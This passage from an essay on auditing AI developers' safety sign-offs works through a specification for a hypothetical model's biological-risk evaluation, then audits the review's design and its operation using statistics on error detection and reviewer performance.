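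A developer that re-examines only the sign-offs that have already caused trouble can't estimate how often its sign-offs are wrong. It should also re-examine a random sample. Recent sign-offs will look better than they are, because their errors have had less time to surface. If half of all errors surface within nine months, only about 7% surface within the first month.

The people who review a safety judgment afterward should not be the ones who signed off on it. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found four shortfalls and judged that each posed minimal risk. That may well be correct, but it is the judgment an outsider would most want to make independently.

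### A specification for one sign-off

Imagine that a developer wants to release a model called Larch 3. Its committee could work from this page:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Statement | The final version of Larch 3 does not give people with undergraduate science degrees substantial help in making a known biological weapon. |
| Material errors | Any error or group of errors that, once corrected, would leave the committee unable to sign. Reviewers check at least for poor elicitation, omitted threat routes, proxies that give no early warning, and tests of the wrong version. |
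| Expectation | Larch 3 will score 60% on a fixed set of laboratory questions, based on the trend in earlier models. The committee files this prediction before testing starts. |
| Investigation trigger | A score 5 or more points above or below 60%. |
| Decision criterion | The committee may sign only if the score plus the elicitation margin is below 70%. Otherwise it records "not ruled out", applies the stronger protection and orders a trial with novices. |
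| Scale | Members rate elicitation separately before they meet, and the lowest rating counts. "Strong" needs no margin, "partial" adds 15 points, and "weak" rules out a sign-off. Each member also gives a percentage chance that the model has the ability. If any figure is 9% or higher, the committee may not sign. |
| Counter-argument | The member with the most serious doubts argues in writing that the statement is false, and names the evidence that would answer the argument. If no member has serious doubts, an outside critic does this. If the objection is open on the day of the sign-off, the committee records "not ruled out". |
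| Detection target | In a yearly test, reviewers catch 14 of 14 critical seeded errors, or 21 of 22, which shows at least 80% detection with 95% confidence. They object to no more than 2 of 20 clean files. |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or somebody finds a better way to elicit its abilities. |

The 80% target comes from the formula for missed errors. If one file in five hides a dangerous ability and reviewers object to 10% of clean files, 80% detection leaves a 5% chance that a signed file is wrong, which is below the committee's 9% limit. If two files in five hid a dangerous ability, the chance would be about 13%, and the developer would need a higher target.

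### Testing the design

As in a financial audit, an internal auditor starts with the design, before looking at any test results.

Reviewers can spot some faults from the numbers alone. Suppose an early draft had a trigger of 12 points. Larch 3 could then have scored 69%, 9 points above the expectation and 1 point below the limit, without anyone being required to ask why.

The auditor then looks for the review step that would catch each material error. Reviewers could catch a test of the wrong version by comparing the digital fingerprint of the tested model's files with that of the model awaiting release. The elicitation ratings check for poor prompts. The auditor finds only one step that could catch an omitted threat route, the counter-argument, and its writer may share the committee's assumptions. The auditor therefore asks the developer to get a list of threat routes from an outside organisation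 that hasn't seen the safety file, and to explain why the tests leave out any route on that list.

The auditor should also test the page against a real failure. With the contractor platforms in mind, the auditor might ask whether anyone can use Larch 3 in a form the testers never examined, such as a contractor version with extra tools. If so, the statement about "the final version" is too narrow.

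### Testing the operation

A year later, the auditor checks whether people followed the page. The auditor picks three of the year's sign-offs at random and adds the one the developer was in the most hurry to finish.

In one file, the expectation is 60% and the score is 61%. The paperwork looks correct, but computer records show that somebody saved the expectation two hours after the scores arrived. The committee had no real expectation, so the trigger could not have worked.

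The auditor also repeats some of the work. For one model, the auditor reruns 50 of the laboratory questions with newly written prompts and compares the answers with those in the file. For one closed objection, the auditor obtains the evidence that supposedly answered it and checks whether that evidence meets the condition the objection's writer set.

In the announced test, reviewers caught 21 of 22 seeded critical errors, which met the target. But they caught only three of the six critical errors that the auditor had arranged to have placed in real files without announcement. If the reviewers had been equally good in both settings, a gap at least this large in the same direction would happen only about 2% of the time. They probably work harder when they know they are being tested.

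The auditor approves the review's design but fails it on operation. At six unannounced errors a year, the reviewers would need more than two years to show 80% detection on real files, even if they never missed another error. In the meantime, the developer could have three people review each file separately and let any one stop the sign-off. If each catches half of the critical errors, and they miss errors independently, together they would catch about 88%. They would also raise more false alarms. If each objects to 10% of clean files, about 27% of clean files would receive at least one objection.
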